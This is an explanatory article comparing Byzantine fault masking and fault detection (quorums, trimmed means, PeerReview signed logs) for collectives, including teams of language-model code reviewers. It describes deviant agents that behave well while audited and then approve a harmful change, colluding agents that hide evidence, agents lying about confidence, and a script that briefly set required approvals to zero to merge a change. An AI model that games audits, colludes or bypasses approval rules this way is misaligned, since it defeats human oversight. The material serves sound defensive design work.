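# Masking faulty agents or identifying and excluding them: consensus, accountability and reputation in agent collectives

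## Faults in groups of agents and the two responses to them

An agent collective is a group of agents that exchange messages and produce joint decisions or results. Examples include the flight computers on an airliner and a team of language-model agents working on the same software. Any collective can contain a deviant agent, a member whose behaviour departs from the group's rules or purpose through error, drift or design. Engineers can limit the damage in two ways. Fault masking combines the members' inputs so that up to a fixed number of faulty members cannot change the outcome, and it does not require identifying them. Fault detection identifies the faulty members so that the others can repair, discount or expel them.

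### A reviewer that approves too much

Code review is a convenient case because language-model agents already do it. On most software teams, a proposed change (a "pull request") enters the shared code, or "merges", only after someone other than its writer approves it. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that approvals from its AI reviewer can count towards a repository's required number, though the setting is off by default. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system of up to seven specialised reviewer agents and a coordinator agent that approves or blocks each change, with a deliberate bias toward approval. The system completed 131,246 reviews in 30 days. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a more cautious arrangement, in which a team of agents comments on nearly every internal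 change but a person still gives the approval.

Suppose four reviewer agents, A, B, C and D, examine every change to a shared system, and a change merges when three of them approve. D approves changes it should reject, such as one that removes a permission check on customer records.

Masking leaves D in place. The bad change has D's approval and needs two more, so if A, B and C do their work it never merges. The number of matching votes needed before a decision counts (three, here) is the quorum. Setting it means balancing safety (the group makes no wrong or conflicting decision) against liveness (the group eventually reaches a decision). D could merge anything alone if the quorum were one, and could block everything by staying silent if it were four. A quorum of three tolerates either behaviour from one member, so the group's fault bound f, the largest number of faulty members for which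 the guarantee holds, is one out of n = 4.

The guarantee assumes that the sound reviewers judge the code correctly. If two of them miss the problem, D's vote decides the outcome. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) argue in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal members split almost evenly, in which case neither choice could be called bad. In code review, one choice can still be bad, because a missing permission check is a security hole however many reviewers overlook it.

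Not every team of reviewers masks faults. Cloudflare's specialists mostly look for different things, so if the security reviewer misses a vulnerability, there may be no other security reviewer to outvote it. The coordinator's verdict is also a single point of failure. Masking needs several members doing the same job. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) proposes roughly this arrangement, in which several independent agents, possibly on different models, must all agree before a change goes in. Cloudflare's reviews cost $1.19 on average and Anthropic's generally cost $15 to $25, so four full reviews per change would cost roughly $5 to $100.

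In detection, someone audits all or a sample of a member's actions by checking them against its record or known correct answers. When the audit finds D's bad approval, the group removes D or gives its votes less weight. If one approval was enough to merge, the bad change is already in. *TNIC* (2025), a design for a trusted network card that supports both kinds of protocol, makes the same distinction. Masking stops an improper action from taking effect, while the detecting protocol lets it happen but guarantees its discovery. Detection lets the group use fewer reviewers per change, and removing D prevents it from approving anything else.

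Both approaches have preconditions that real teams can fail to meet. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines the records of Bashi AI, a fintech startup where coding agents opened, approved and merged changes through people's accounts. Between 3 and 16 October, all 263 merges into the main branch (excluding those by an automated dependency bot) had the required approval from a second account. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by the lead, which made detection difficult: if one of those approvals had been bad, the record could not have shown whether a person or an agent was at fault. Masking was also vulnerable, because the agents' credentials could be used to change the approval rule. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one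 change, and restored the rule ten seconds later.

### From Byzantine generals to fault detectors

The theory of masking grew out of SIFT, a project to build a fault-tolerant aircraft computer. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed that three processors cannot outvote a single faulty one if it sends different values to the other two. Engineers had generally assumed that three were enough. The 1982 paper retold the problem as a story about generals around an enemy city, some of them traitors, who can communicate only by messenger. Lamport later explained that a story about dining philosophers had won another problem more attention than it deserved, and that this one needed a story too.

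With three generals, a loyal lieutenant may be unable to tell who the traitor is. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack", then hears from Lieutenant 2 that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases. Adding a fourth general solves this. Each of the three lieutenants now tells the others what the commander sent and takes the majority of the three values. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, the other two each hold two true values and one false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends three different values, all three lieutenants end up with the same three values, so the same rule gives them the same decision. In general, coping with f traitors this way takes at least 3f + 1 generals. A member with a Byzantine fault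 may behave in any way, including lying, staying silent, telling different members different things, or colluding.

The same paper also contains a basis for detecting traitors. A digital signature is a tag on a message that only its owner can produce and anyone can check. Suppose the traitorous commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other. Once the lieutenants exchange the orders, both hold contradictory orders with the commander's signature, so both know the commander is the traitor. The algorithm does not use this knowledge. Each lieutenant applies the same rule to the same set of orders, so they reach the same decision. But the two orders together are a proof of guilt, a set of signed messages that no rule-following member could have produced.

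*The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2006) proposes that members monitor one another instead of hiding the symptoms of faults. A detector should be complete, meaning that whenever a correct member observes the effects of a fault, the system eventually generates evidence against at least one faulty member. It should also be accurate, meaning that it never generates valid evidence against a correct member. Much of the paper's argument is that detection needs fewer resources than masking. With up to f faulty members, detection needs f + 1 members and masking needs 3f + 1, because a single correct member is enough to find a fault. Checking can also be postponed until the system is less busy. The paper expects the threat of exposure to deter some faults, but concedes that detection is weaker than masking and is insufficient where harm is serious and irreversible,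 as when a faulty member deletes every copy of an important document.

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) described a working system that gives each member a tamper-evident log that the others can inspect. Its goal is accountability, which means that evidence third parties can check links a harmful deviation to the member who committed it. Reputation scores are a looser form of detection that doesn't require proof. A score is a number that summarises a member's past conduct, and the group uses it to decide how much weight or work to give that member. *PeerReview* criticised such scores because they typically catch only members who misbehave repeatedly, and because a coalition can use them to denounce an innocent member. Still, a score can draw on evidence much too weak to prove a fault, and with a reviewer like D that may be the only evidence available.

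### What counts as a fault

*The Fault Detection Problem* (Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, 2009) divides all possible faults into four classes and proves that a general-purpose detector, working only from evidence of messages sent and received, can exist for exactly two of them, commission faults and omission faults. A commission fault is sending something the rules forbid, as when D tells A that it approved a change and tells B that it rejected the same change. An omission fault is failing to send something the rules require, as when D never returns a verdict. Omission is harder to prove because a missing message may only be late. PeerReview therefore marks a silent member as "suspected", which the member can clear by answering, and reserves "exposed" for a member against whom there is proof.

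D's actual offence fits neither class well. Any reviewer may send "approve" about any change, so a wrong approval breaks no rule of the voting procedure. Haeberlen and colleagues described the general problem as the letter of the law against its spirit. A detector compares conduct with the protocol, so it passes conduct that obeys the protocol's text but defeats its purpose. PeerReview's own check adds to the difficulty because it replays a member's log on a reference copy of the program and looks for different outputs, which works only if a correct member always gives the same output for the same input. Two sound language-model reviewers can disagree about a change, and one of them can give a different answer on a second run. "Deviant agent" is thus a wider term than "faulty node", and much of the trouble in comparing the two approaches comes from agents that are deviant but not faulty.

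### Four kinds of deviant agent

Distributed computing mostly sorts faulty members by what they can do. *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023), for example, separates "benign" members, whose faults can only keep a decision from finishing, from deceitful and fully Byzantine ones. The choice between masking and detection depends at least as much on where the deviation comes from and whether checking changes it. D could be any of the following.

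D may err at random, missing some fraction of flaws at the same rate whether or not anyone is watching. Monperrus notes that an unsure human reviewer will typically say so, while a language model may silently approve. Random error is the easiest kind for both approaches to handle, since three other votes can outweigh it and auditing a modest sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate.

D may have drifted, perhaps because a model update or a long accumulation of instructions has left it treating missing permission checks as acceptable. It conceals nothing and will explain its reasons if an engineer asks. Its errors are systematic, so an audit finds them quickly if it includes the right type of change and otherwise misses them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical Byzantine guarantees do not apply to such agents because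 they are unpredictable, deviate gradually, and can become faulty in varying numbers. This seems partly right. Masking does not depend on noticing a deviation, so gradual drift is no worse for it than a sudden change as long as no more than f members deviate. But if the update that changed D also changed A, B and C, the number of deviant members would exceed f and the guarantee would fail.

D may deviate strategically, timing or shaping its deviation according to how it expects the group to check it. For example, it might review carefully for months, especially where it expects an audit, and then wrongly approve the one change that matters. *GeoShield* (2025), a fault-detection system for machinery spread over several regions, treats a compromised member that acts correctly as undetectable but harmless, since it does what a correct member would do. This holds only while the good behaviour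 lasts, and that behaviour builds trust that a strategic agent can later exploit.

D may also belong to a colluding group. If C votes with D, one honest mistake by A or B is enough to merge a bad change. If B joins too, the three can merge it on their own. Colluders can also obstruct detection. In one of PeerReview's examples, a member sees another break the rules and passes nothing on, so no honest member can ever prove the violation. The paper calls the silent member an accomplice. Collusion is easy to confuse with correlated errors, which several members make because they share a model, data, instructions or tools, since both produce the same vote count. But correlated errors involve no plot to uncover, and expelling D does little good if A, B and C are prone to the same error.

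A single wrong approval looks the same whichever kind of D produced it. The group usually has to choose its defence before it knows which kind it faces.

### The question

For each kind of deviant agent, which approach limits harm better, under which assumptions, and how much does it add in reviewers, audits and delay? In the example, harm includes bad changes that get merged, good changes that D blocks, and the loss of a sound reviewer whom the group expels by mistake.

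Results from experiments with language-model agents appear to conflict. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups solving school mathematics problems maintained consensus with up to six of seven members malicious, far beyond the classical limit of one third. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), which tested two small Qwen3 models, found that a single Byzantine agent was enough to make consensus collapse. Groups with no Byzantine agent also reached agreement less often when their instructions mentioned that one might exist.

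The most likely explanation is that the tasks differed. A sound agent can check a sum for itself and ignore six liars. In the second experiment, the agents only had to agree on a number, and no number was better than another, so they could rely only on each other's messages. Neither result contradicts the one-third limit, because that theorem covers the worst the faulty members could do, while the experiments tried particular misbehaviours. Code review lies between the two tasks. A reviewer can run a test to see whether the permission check still works, but must judge whether a change is a reasonable risk.

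Other assumptions matter as much. Voting helps against D only if A, B and C do not fail along with it. Auditing helps only if D's misconduct leaves observable evidence and D cannot wait to misbehave until the auditors stop checking. Expulsion works only if agents cannot easily replace or multiply their identities. Otherwise, D might return under a new name with a clean record (whitewashing), or its operator might enrol a dozen Sybil identities, all under its control, and outvote everyone else. Expelling the wrong agent can be worse than expelling none. If the group removes A by mistake and keeps its quorum of three, only B, C and D remain, and D can block every merge by staying silent.

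## The case for masking faults by consensus

A group that masks faults never has to choose a member to expel, so it cannot expel the wrong one. It doesn't need to know whether D is careless, has drifted or is hostile, or even that D is deviant. Masking also acts before the merge, which matters most where harm is hard to reverse, as with customer records that leak an hour later.

The guarantee covers any behaviour by up to f members, including a strategic D that reviews carefully for months before approving one bad change. Those months could earn D extra influence in a group that weighted votes by past conduct, but under a fixed quorum of three D always has one vote. Learning the audit schedule doesn't help D either, since the other reviewers vote on every change. D's wrong approval is still two votes short of the quorum, even if nobody could ever prove it was misconduct.

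### Why masking one fault takes four members

The 3f + 1 bound follows from requiring both liveness and safety. Let q be the quorum size in a group of n members, up to f of whom may be faulty.

Liveness requires that the group can still decide when all f faulty members stay silent. Only n − f votes are then certain to arrive, so q can be at most n − f.

Safety requires that two conflicting decisions never both reach a quorum. Any two quorums of q members out of n share at least 2q − n members, which zkSecurity, a security firm, calls quorum intersection in its research notes. Only a faulty member would vote for both decisions, so the overlap must include at least one sound member. With at most f faulty members, this means 2q − n ≥ f + 1.

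Putting the largest permitted quorum, q = n − f, into that condition gives n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1. For f = 1, the smallest group has four members and a quorum of three. Any two sets of three reviewers out of four share at least two reviewers, and D can be only one of them, so "merge" and "reject" could both get three votes only if a sound reviewer voted for both.

With three members, the quorum could be at most two, and any two different pairs share only one member. If that member is D, it can lead A and B to opposite decisions by telling them different things, as the traitorous commander did.

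Waiting for every vote would not help, because a reviewer that has not answered may be faulty or merely slow. If the group goes ahead with three votes, they might include D's and leave out a sound reviewer's. Course slides from the University of Washington describe a quorum of 2f + 1 as f bad members plus a majority of the good ones. In the example, any three votes include at least two from A, B and C.

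No protocol can tolerate more faults than the bound allows in this general setting. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' course text *Consensus* also proves that agreement takes at least f + 1 rounds of messages, so tolerating more faults takes more time as well as more members. The bound loosens if members sign their messages and know the longest time a message can take. A majority of non-faulty members can then be enough.

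For many years these protocols were mostly of theoretical interest. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, wrote that earlier algorithms either assumed a known limit on message delays or were too slow to use. In their protocol one member, the primary, assigns each request a place in the order. The members then vote in two rounds. The first round stops a faulty primary from giving two requests the same place, and the second preserves the order if the group has to replace the primary.

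According to slides from the University of Utah, the correctness argument assumes that members fail independently. It also assumes that they start in the same state and run deterministic operations, so that sound members produce identical results. Castro and Liskov conceded, in a passage quoted in a 2015 blog post on the paper, that their approach cannot mask a software error that occurs at every member. This is a real worry for four reviewers built on one model. The need for identical results is a more immediate problem. Sound reviewers can cast matching votes to approve or reject, but they will rarely write the same answer or estimate the same number.

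### Trimming extreme reports

If reviewers estimate how many hours of testing a change needs and their estimates are averaged, one deviant can move the result any distance. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove in *RoPoLL* that, under ordinary polling, a single corrupted judge can likewise introduce unlimited bias into a panel of language models that scores other models' outputs. The faults they consider include flattery and needless refusals as well as attacks.

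A trimmed mean limits the damage from faulty reports by dropping the f highest and f lowest reports before averaging. If sound agents A, B and C report 10, 11 and 12 hours, their average is 11. When a faulty fourth agent also reports, the group drops the highest and lowest of the four reports and averages the other two.

| D's report | Plain average | Reports the group drops | Trimmed average |
|---|---|---|---|
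| 0 | 8.25 | D's 0 and C's 12 | 10.5 |
| 11 | 11 | A's 10 and C's 12 | 11 |
| 12 | 11.25 | A's 10 and one of the two 12s | 11.5 |
| 100 | 33.25 | A's 10 and D's 100 | 11.5 |

The trimmed average is 11.5 whether D says 12 or 100. Trimming limits D's influence to half an hour in either direction, but a deviant that shifts every estimate by that much can still cause a good deal of error over time. Trimming can also be less accurate than plain averaging when the lie is modest. If D says 12, the plain average is closer to 11.

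The calculation does not show which agent is faulty. It drops A's honest report of 10 in three of the four rows, and when D reports 11, both dropped reports are honest. An auditor who treated a dropped report as a sign of guilt would suspect A before D.

The cap holds for any group with at most f deviants. If a report survived the trimming and was higher than every sound report, it would have to come from a deviant, and so would the f reports above it that the group had already dropped. That would make f + 1 deviants, more than the group has. The same argument applies to the lowest reports, so every surviving report lies within the range of the sound ones.

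Robots in a swarm have no central place to do this calculation, and each may hear only from its neighbours. They can use a rule called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), which *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues, 2022) describes and verifies with a proof assistant. In each round, an agent takes the neighbours' values that are higher than its own and discards the f highest, or all of them if there are fewer than f. It does the same with the values lower than its own, discarding the f lowest. Then it moves to a weighted average of its own value and the remaining ones.

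With the same four agents, equal weights and D repeating 100, A discards the 100 and averages 10, 11 and 12 to get 11. B and C each discard the 100 and A's 10, and both move to 11.5. In the next round B and C stay at 11.5 while A moves to about 11.33, and A keeps getting closer to them after that. If D repeats 12 instead, C doesn't discard it, because it is no higher than C's own value. The three then settle at about 11.58, so this more plausible lie moves the group slightly further than repeating 100 does.

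Tekriwal and colleagues prove that when deviants send all their neighbours the same value, the sound agents' values stay within the range they already span, whatever the shape of the network. The agents may still fail to converge, because filtering can also remove information they need. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) gives an example with two well-connected sets of agents, in which each agent has a single neighbour in the other set. One set starts at a value a and the other at b. Every agent discards the one outlying value it sees, so no agent ever changes its value, even though there are no deviants.

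A condition called robustness rules out such standoffs. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. The standoff network is only 1-robust. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) reports that (2f + 1)-robustness is enough when no sound agent has more than f Byzantine neighbours, and that some 2f-robust networks fail. Tekriwal and colleagues verified an exact condition for at most f deviants that tell everyone the same thing. This condition, (f + 1, f + 1)-robustness, also depends on how many agents have enough outside neighbours. Four fully connected agents meet it for f = 1.

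The network's designer has to check these conditions, but the agents do not need to know the network's layout or identify misbehaving neighbours. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) presents this as the method's main advantage.

The way members are connected also affects language-model teams that don't vote or trim. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, introduced errors into agents' responses in six systems across four tasks. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where one agent directs two others that talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the two other structures. Letting agents challenge one another's output, or adding an inspector to correct messages, recovered up to 96.4% of the errors. These measures take fewer resources than a full quorum, but they don't guarantee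 that the team can tolerate a given number of faulty agents, and the inspector can itself be faulty.

### Agreement among language-model agents without a protocol

A quorum or a trimming rule is ordinary code, but language-model agents that are merely asked to reach agreement may fail to do so. *Can AI Agents Agree?* had agents propose whole numbers from 0 to 50, explain their proposals, and vote on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, and failed if they hadn't done so after 50 rounds. A run counted as valid only if every honest agent held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

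Across 600 runs with no deviant agents, the groups reached valid agreement in 41.6%. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B, so stronger models would probably do better. It fell from 46.6% in groups of four agents to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. A warning about possible Byzantine agents lowered the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

When the experimenters added one to four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones, most failures were timeouts, and the agents still rarely agreed on an invalid value. In code review, the likely equivalent is a queue of unmerged changes rather than a security hole, and a defender of masking can fairly call this the better way to fail. But a group that usually cannot finish isn't much use, and this one often could not finish even when every member was honest.

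This is only weak evidence against masking, because the agents were improvising and nothing filtered what they received. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model, and added a trimming step. Before an agent saw the others' proposals, ordinary code removed the highest and lowest ones, as many from each end as there were deviants. Agreement rose to about 100%. In one set of ten runs per condition, unfiltered groups agreed 10% of the time with two deviants and 30% with four, while filtered groups always agreed.

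A team will rarely know the exact number of deviants, so Anand and Pappas also fixed the filter to remove six numbers from each end and varied the true number of deviants. With zero, two or four deviants, filtered groups agreed in every run, while unfiltered groups agreed in 60%, 30% and 20% of runs, respectively. The filter helped even with no deviants, presumably because it gave the honest agents a narrower range of numbers to settle on.

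The test was fairly easy for the filter. The deviants were told to push towards the extremes, which trimming removes, and they did not know the filter existed. Anand and Pappas note that an adversary proposing values inside the honest range could evade it. Their definition of success was also looser, since the final number did not have to be anyone's starting value. Still, the result suggests that a collective should put its agreement rule in code and have the models supply the judgements that go into it.

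### Filtering answers instead of numbers

Written answers have no highest or lowest value to trim, so designers of masking schemes for language-model agents attach a score to each answer and filter on the scores. Their designs differ mainly in who supplies the score.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer a question without seeing one another's work. Separate evaluator agents then score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as logical consistency and whether it contains invented facts. The system treats each evaluator's scores for an answer as a point in five-dimensional space and combines the points by taking their geometric median, the location with the smallest total distance to all of them. It selects the answer with the highest combined score.

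The geometric median resists extreme marks because each point pulls on it equally, however far away it is. An evaluator that gives all zeros therefore has no more pull than one whose marks are slightly low. The design relies on signed messages and a known limit on delays, so it needs only a majority of evaluators to be non-faulty, rather than two thirds.

On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, DecentLLMs got 71 right. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for a two-thirds quorum and 50 for a simple majority, both voting on a single leader's proposal. Instead of running those systems, they assumed the leader would propose an answer about a third or halfway down the ranking, because agents with worse answers would vote for it. The comparison therefore shows the value of picking the best-ranked answer over a middling one, but is little evidence of how real leaders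 perform. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach consensus regardless of the number of Byzantine agents, while the simulated delay of leader-based systems grew with each consecutive bad leader.

Jo and Park also took one question and added Byzantine evaluators to eight honest ones. The system chose a correct answer with up to six Byzantine evaluators. With seven, the deviant worker's answer won, although honest evaluators were still the majority. The honest evaluators disagreed a good deal, and wider disagreement gives colluders more room to shift the median. In the same example, the panel gave one wrong answer a combined score of 83.0 and a correct one 55.6. The experimenters had made the deviant answer easy to mark down by inserting advertisements and changing its numbers at random, so a careful, well-written lie would be a harder test.

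CP-WBFT, the method in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, uses each agent's confidence in its own answer. An agent first adopts the answer of any neighbour more confident than itself. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties. The confidence score can come from asking the model to state it or from a classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether the answer is correct.

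With the classifier, groups of seven chose correctly every time even though six members were "Byzantine", a fault rate of 85.7%. These six agents ran Llama 3, a weaker model than the seventh agent's Llama 3.1, and gave wrong answers by mistake, not to deceive. The experimenters had also picked ten questions per task on which the stronger model tended to be right and the weaker ones wrong. Before any discussion, 14.29% of the answers, or one in seven, were correct. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier trained to recognise correct answers can pick out the one correct answer among seven, but not that a group can survive six members who lie.

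Stated confidence was less dependable. On school mathematics, groups using it reached the right answer 90 to 100% of the time, but 59 to 70% of individual answers were already right at the start, so most of the "Byzantine" agents can't have been wrong very often. On XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, group accuracy was only 20 to 40%.

The rule is also vulnerable to any member that lies about its confidence. An agent that always claims certainty can beat any number of honest agents that admit some doubt. Reading activations would make such a lie harder, but the operator of the collective would need access to every model's internals.

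Lee, Yun and colleagues tested that weakness in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (ICML 2026) and proposed an alternative called Self-Anchored Consensus. Each agent scores its neighbours' answers and its own, ignoring any confidence the neighbours claim. It discards up to f of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those it scores below its own. It then revises its answer using the rest and repeats the process.

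Because agents discard only the lowest-scoring answers, the network needs to be (f + 1)-robust rather than (2f + 1)-robust. This guarantees that, after filtering, each agent still has some neighbours to hear from, the network does not split into isolated parts, and no surviving answer scores below the worst answer from a reliable agent. But the receiving agent scores answers by its own opinion, so, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, an overconfident agent can mark down correct answers and stay wrong.

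Their main experiments used four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that replayed a weak model's answers while claiming complete confidence. On 100 competition mathematics problems, the majority answer among the non-adversarial agents was right 78 to 79% of the time, compared with 38 to 49% under CP-WBFT. Most of that difference arose because CP-WBFT made the strong agents worse. They scored 77 to 81% before they exchanged anything, and dropped to 41 to 50% under CP-WBFT.

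The same is true of the most striking result, on problems from HMMT-25, a student mathematics tournament. Four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol faced three adversaries. Self-Anchored Consensus kept the honest majority at 93.3% accuracy, while CP-WBFT fell to 10%. But all four honest agents started with the correct answer to every problem, so a plain vote of all seven agents, without discussion, would have scored 100%. Six rounds of discussion among seven agents take 91 model calls per question, and here they slightly lowered the group's accuracy. Discussion helped the weaker agents in most of the other tests, so it may be worth the extra calls when few members can solve the problem alone.

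Lee and colleagues tried only one kind of adversary, in groups of seven and nine. None of the three designs has been tested against a deviant agent that learns how the others score answers and writes a wrong answer they will rate highly. Such an agent would not matter much to a trimmed mean, which caps how wrong the result can be whatever the deviant reports. The language-model designs have no such cap, so their protection depends on how well sound agents can recognise a good answer.

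### Vetoes and the member that always blocks

Some teams combine voting with a veto, so that a single serious objection halts a change. Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, simulated this for AI validators in software development. Each validator can pass a piece of work, warn about it or block it. Any block stops the work before the system counts votes. Prifti and colleagues modelled five validators that each judged correctly 70% of the time, then replaced some with validators that always gave the same verdict.

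The arrangement held up well against validators that approved everything. A rule requiring unanimous approval let through 2.2% of bad work when three of the five validators were compromised, and 14.8% when four were. A rule requiring only one approval let through 0.8% with one compromised validator. That figure is low because of the veto. All four sound validators had to miss the problem, and the chance of that is 0.3 to the fourth power, or about 0.8%.

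A single validator that blocked everything stopped all good work under every voting rule, because the votes were never used.

The result shows a serious problem with vetoes, but not with a properly sized quorum, which lets the group proceed without f of its members. Giving each member a veto reduces f to zero. Without vetoes, however, a lone reviewer who has spotted a real flaw can't stop the change.

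Prifti and colleagues defend the veto by arguing that a needless halt is visible and does less harm than a defect that ships unnoticed. Each halt produces a record of which validator blocked the work and why, so a person can decide what to do. A team can also remove a validator's power to block while still letting it report. Both remedies depend on someone noticing which validator is at fault. That is easy when it blocks everything, but much harder when it blocks one good change in twenty and gives a plausible reason each time.

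## The case for signed logs and proof of guilt

Removing a faulty validator requires evidence that can convince members who didn't see the fault themselves. Without it, if A and D accuse each other, nobody else can tell who is right. Yumerefendi and Chase (2004), in *Trust but verify*, proposed designing network services to keep digitally signed records of their actions and internal state. Others could use these records to check a service's conduct and prove who was responsible when something went wrong. The records might also be legally binding, which would help organisations that run services together under contract.

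A year later, Yumerefendi and Chase still thought a technique that would work for any application was out of reach, according to a 2006 paper by Haeberlen and colleagues. Haeberlen and colleagues argue that such a technique is worth having, and they sketch one called PeerReview.

### What a group saves by detecting faults

Detecting one fault takes two members, while masking it takes four. If D reviews a change and A later repeats the review, A can catch D without help. In a longer version of the 2006 paper, Haeberlen and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict the proof that agreement needs 3f + 1 members, because a detection system does not guarantee safety. The two extra reviewers in the masking group prevent the bad merge, which A's later check cannot do.

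The longer version also counts messages per request. Castro and Liskov's masking protocol sends 18f² + 9f + 2, and PeerReview sends f² + 3f + 2.

| Faults (f) | Members, masking | Members, detection | Messages, masking | Messages, detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 29 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 92 | 12 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 191 | 20 |

Part of the difference comes from the smaller group, and the count covers only one masking protocol, from 1999. Language-model reviewers would also save little by sending fewer messages, because most of their work is reading the code. Their savings depend on the number of full reviews, which falls from four to two when f is one. Auditing only a sample of D's reviews would reduce the work of detection further, but would miss some bad approvals.

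A detecting group can also run on less capacity. A masking group cannot answer until most of its members have processed the request, so every member needs enough capacity for peak load. With detection, one member answers immediately and the others check the answer when load is low, so each needs only enough capacity for the average load. However, delaying the checks also delays the discovery of faults.

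Masking also stops working once a third of the members are faulty, whereas a correct member can detect faults however many of the others are faulty. Haeberlen and colleagues give 90% as an example. This advantage is limited, because in a group of ten with nine deviants, the nine can do a great deal of harm before anyone exposes them. Afterwards the remaining member knows whom to avoid but is the only one left to do the work.

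Detection also makes repair possible. A group that only masks D's fault leaves D in place, so if B fails a year later, two of the four members are faulty and the group's guarantee no longer holds. Finding and repairing D before then restores the group's ability to tolerate another fault. Repair can also undo some harm. For example, a file system can return to an earlier backup if someone notices the fault before the corrupt data spreads to the backups too.

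The last argument is deterrence. A member that risks isolation has less reason to cheat, and if its identity can be traced to a real owner, the owner has a reason to keep it working properly. The threat of isolation doesn't directly prevent D's random errors, though it might make D's operator more careful.

The main weakness remains that exposing a member does not undo irreversible harm, as Haeberlen and colleagues concede. Their later PeerReview paper gives the example of a cash machine that pays out money it shouldn't. A bad code change is partly reversible. Reverting it restores the missing permission check, but any customer records that leaked in the meantime stay leaked. Whether detection is enough therefore depends on how much damage D's change can do before the audit.

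### How PeerReview catches a storage node

Haeberlen and colleagues illustrated the protocol in 2006 with a case like this one. A storage node, S, accepts an object from a client, X. Later another client, Y, asks for the object, and S replies that it doesn't have it. Neither client can detect the fault alone, because X has only a receipt, Y has only a plausible answer, and the two may never communicate.

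In PeerReview, when X sends the object, X records the message in its log and signs it. S must also record the message and return a signed acknowledgement. Each entry for a received message must include the sender's signature, so S cannot invent a message from X. If S doesn't acknowledge the message, X forwards it to S's witnesses, the members who audit S, and they demand that S accept it.

Each log is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and finding different data with the same fingerprint is infeasible in practice. If entry k has sequence number sₖ, type tₖ (such as "send" or "receive") and content cₖ, its hash is

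hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ)),

where ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. Because each hash includes the one before it, changing an old entry changes every hash that follows.

S also has to commit to its log in public. Every message and acknowledgement it sends carries an authenticator, which is S's signature on the latest sequence number and hash. The authenticator in X's receipt commits S to a log in which the object arrived. If S later deletes that entry, it can no longer produce a log that matches its signature.

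S might try to get around this by keeping two logs, one that records the object's arrival and one that omits it, so that "no such object" is the correct reply to Y in the second. Either log would pass inspection by itself. But X and Y both forward the authenticators they received to S's witnesses. A witness takes the ones with the lowest and highest sequence numbers, asks S for every entry in between, and recomputes the hashes. No single chain can contain the hashes that S signed for both clients, so any log S hands over conflicts with an authenticator S signed. The log and that authenticator together are a proof of guilt.

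The witness also goes through S's log for authenticators that other members sent to S and passes them to those members' witnesses. Otherwise S could protect an accomplice by withholding the accomplice's signed messages.

S could instead keep one accurate log and lie to Y. The log would then show the object arriving, Y's request, and the false reply. To catch the lie, the witness starts a reference copy of S's software from a recent snapshot, feeds it the logged inputs, and compares its outputs with those in the log. The copy returns the object, but the log S signed shows S refusing the request.

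The check doesn't need a written rule that storage nodes must return what they store, because the reference copy already behaves that way. It can therefore catch kinds of misbehaviour that its designers never thought of, but it cannot show why S misbehaved. The proof looks the same whether S censored the object or lost it to a failing disk, so a group deciding whether to repair or expel S would need other evidence of the cause.

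### Verdicts and guarantees

Each member labels every other member as exposed, suspected or trusted. A member is exposed once there is proof of its guilt, and suspected while it leaves a valid challenge unanswered, such as a demand for part of its log or for an acknowledgement. Otherwise it is trusted. A correct but slow member may move back and forth between trusted and suspected. Members can refuse to deal with a suspected member, so a faulty member can be shut out even if it stays silent.

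Other members fetch the evidence and check it themselves, either by repeating the witness's calculation or by sending S the unanswered challenge again, so they do not have to trust the witness.

Completeness covers both suspicion and exposure. If a member ignores a message from a correct member and never acknowledges it, every correct member eventually suspects it permanently. If a member breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct member, every correct member eventually exposes or permanently suspects either that member or a faulty accomplice. The member caught may therefore be an accomplice who hid the evidence rather than the original offender. Each such case still removes at least one faulty member, so a finite number of faulty members can disrupt the correct ones for only a finite time. This reasoning fails if expelled members can keep returning under new names.

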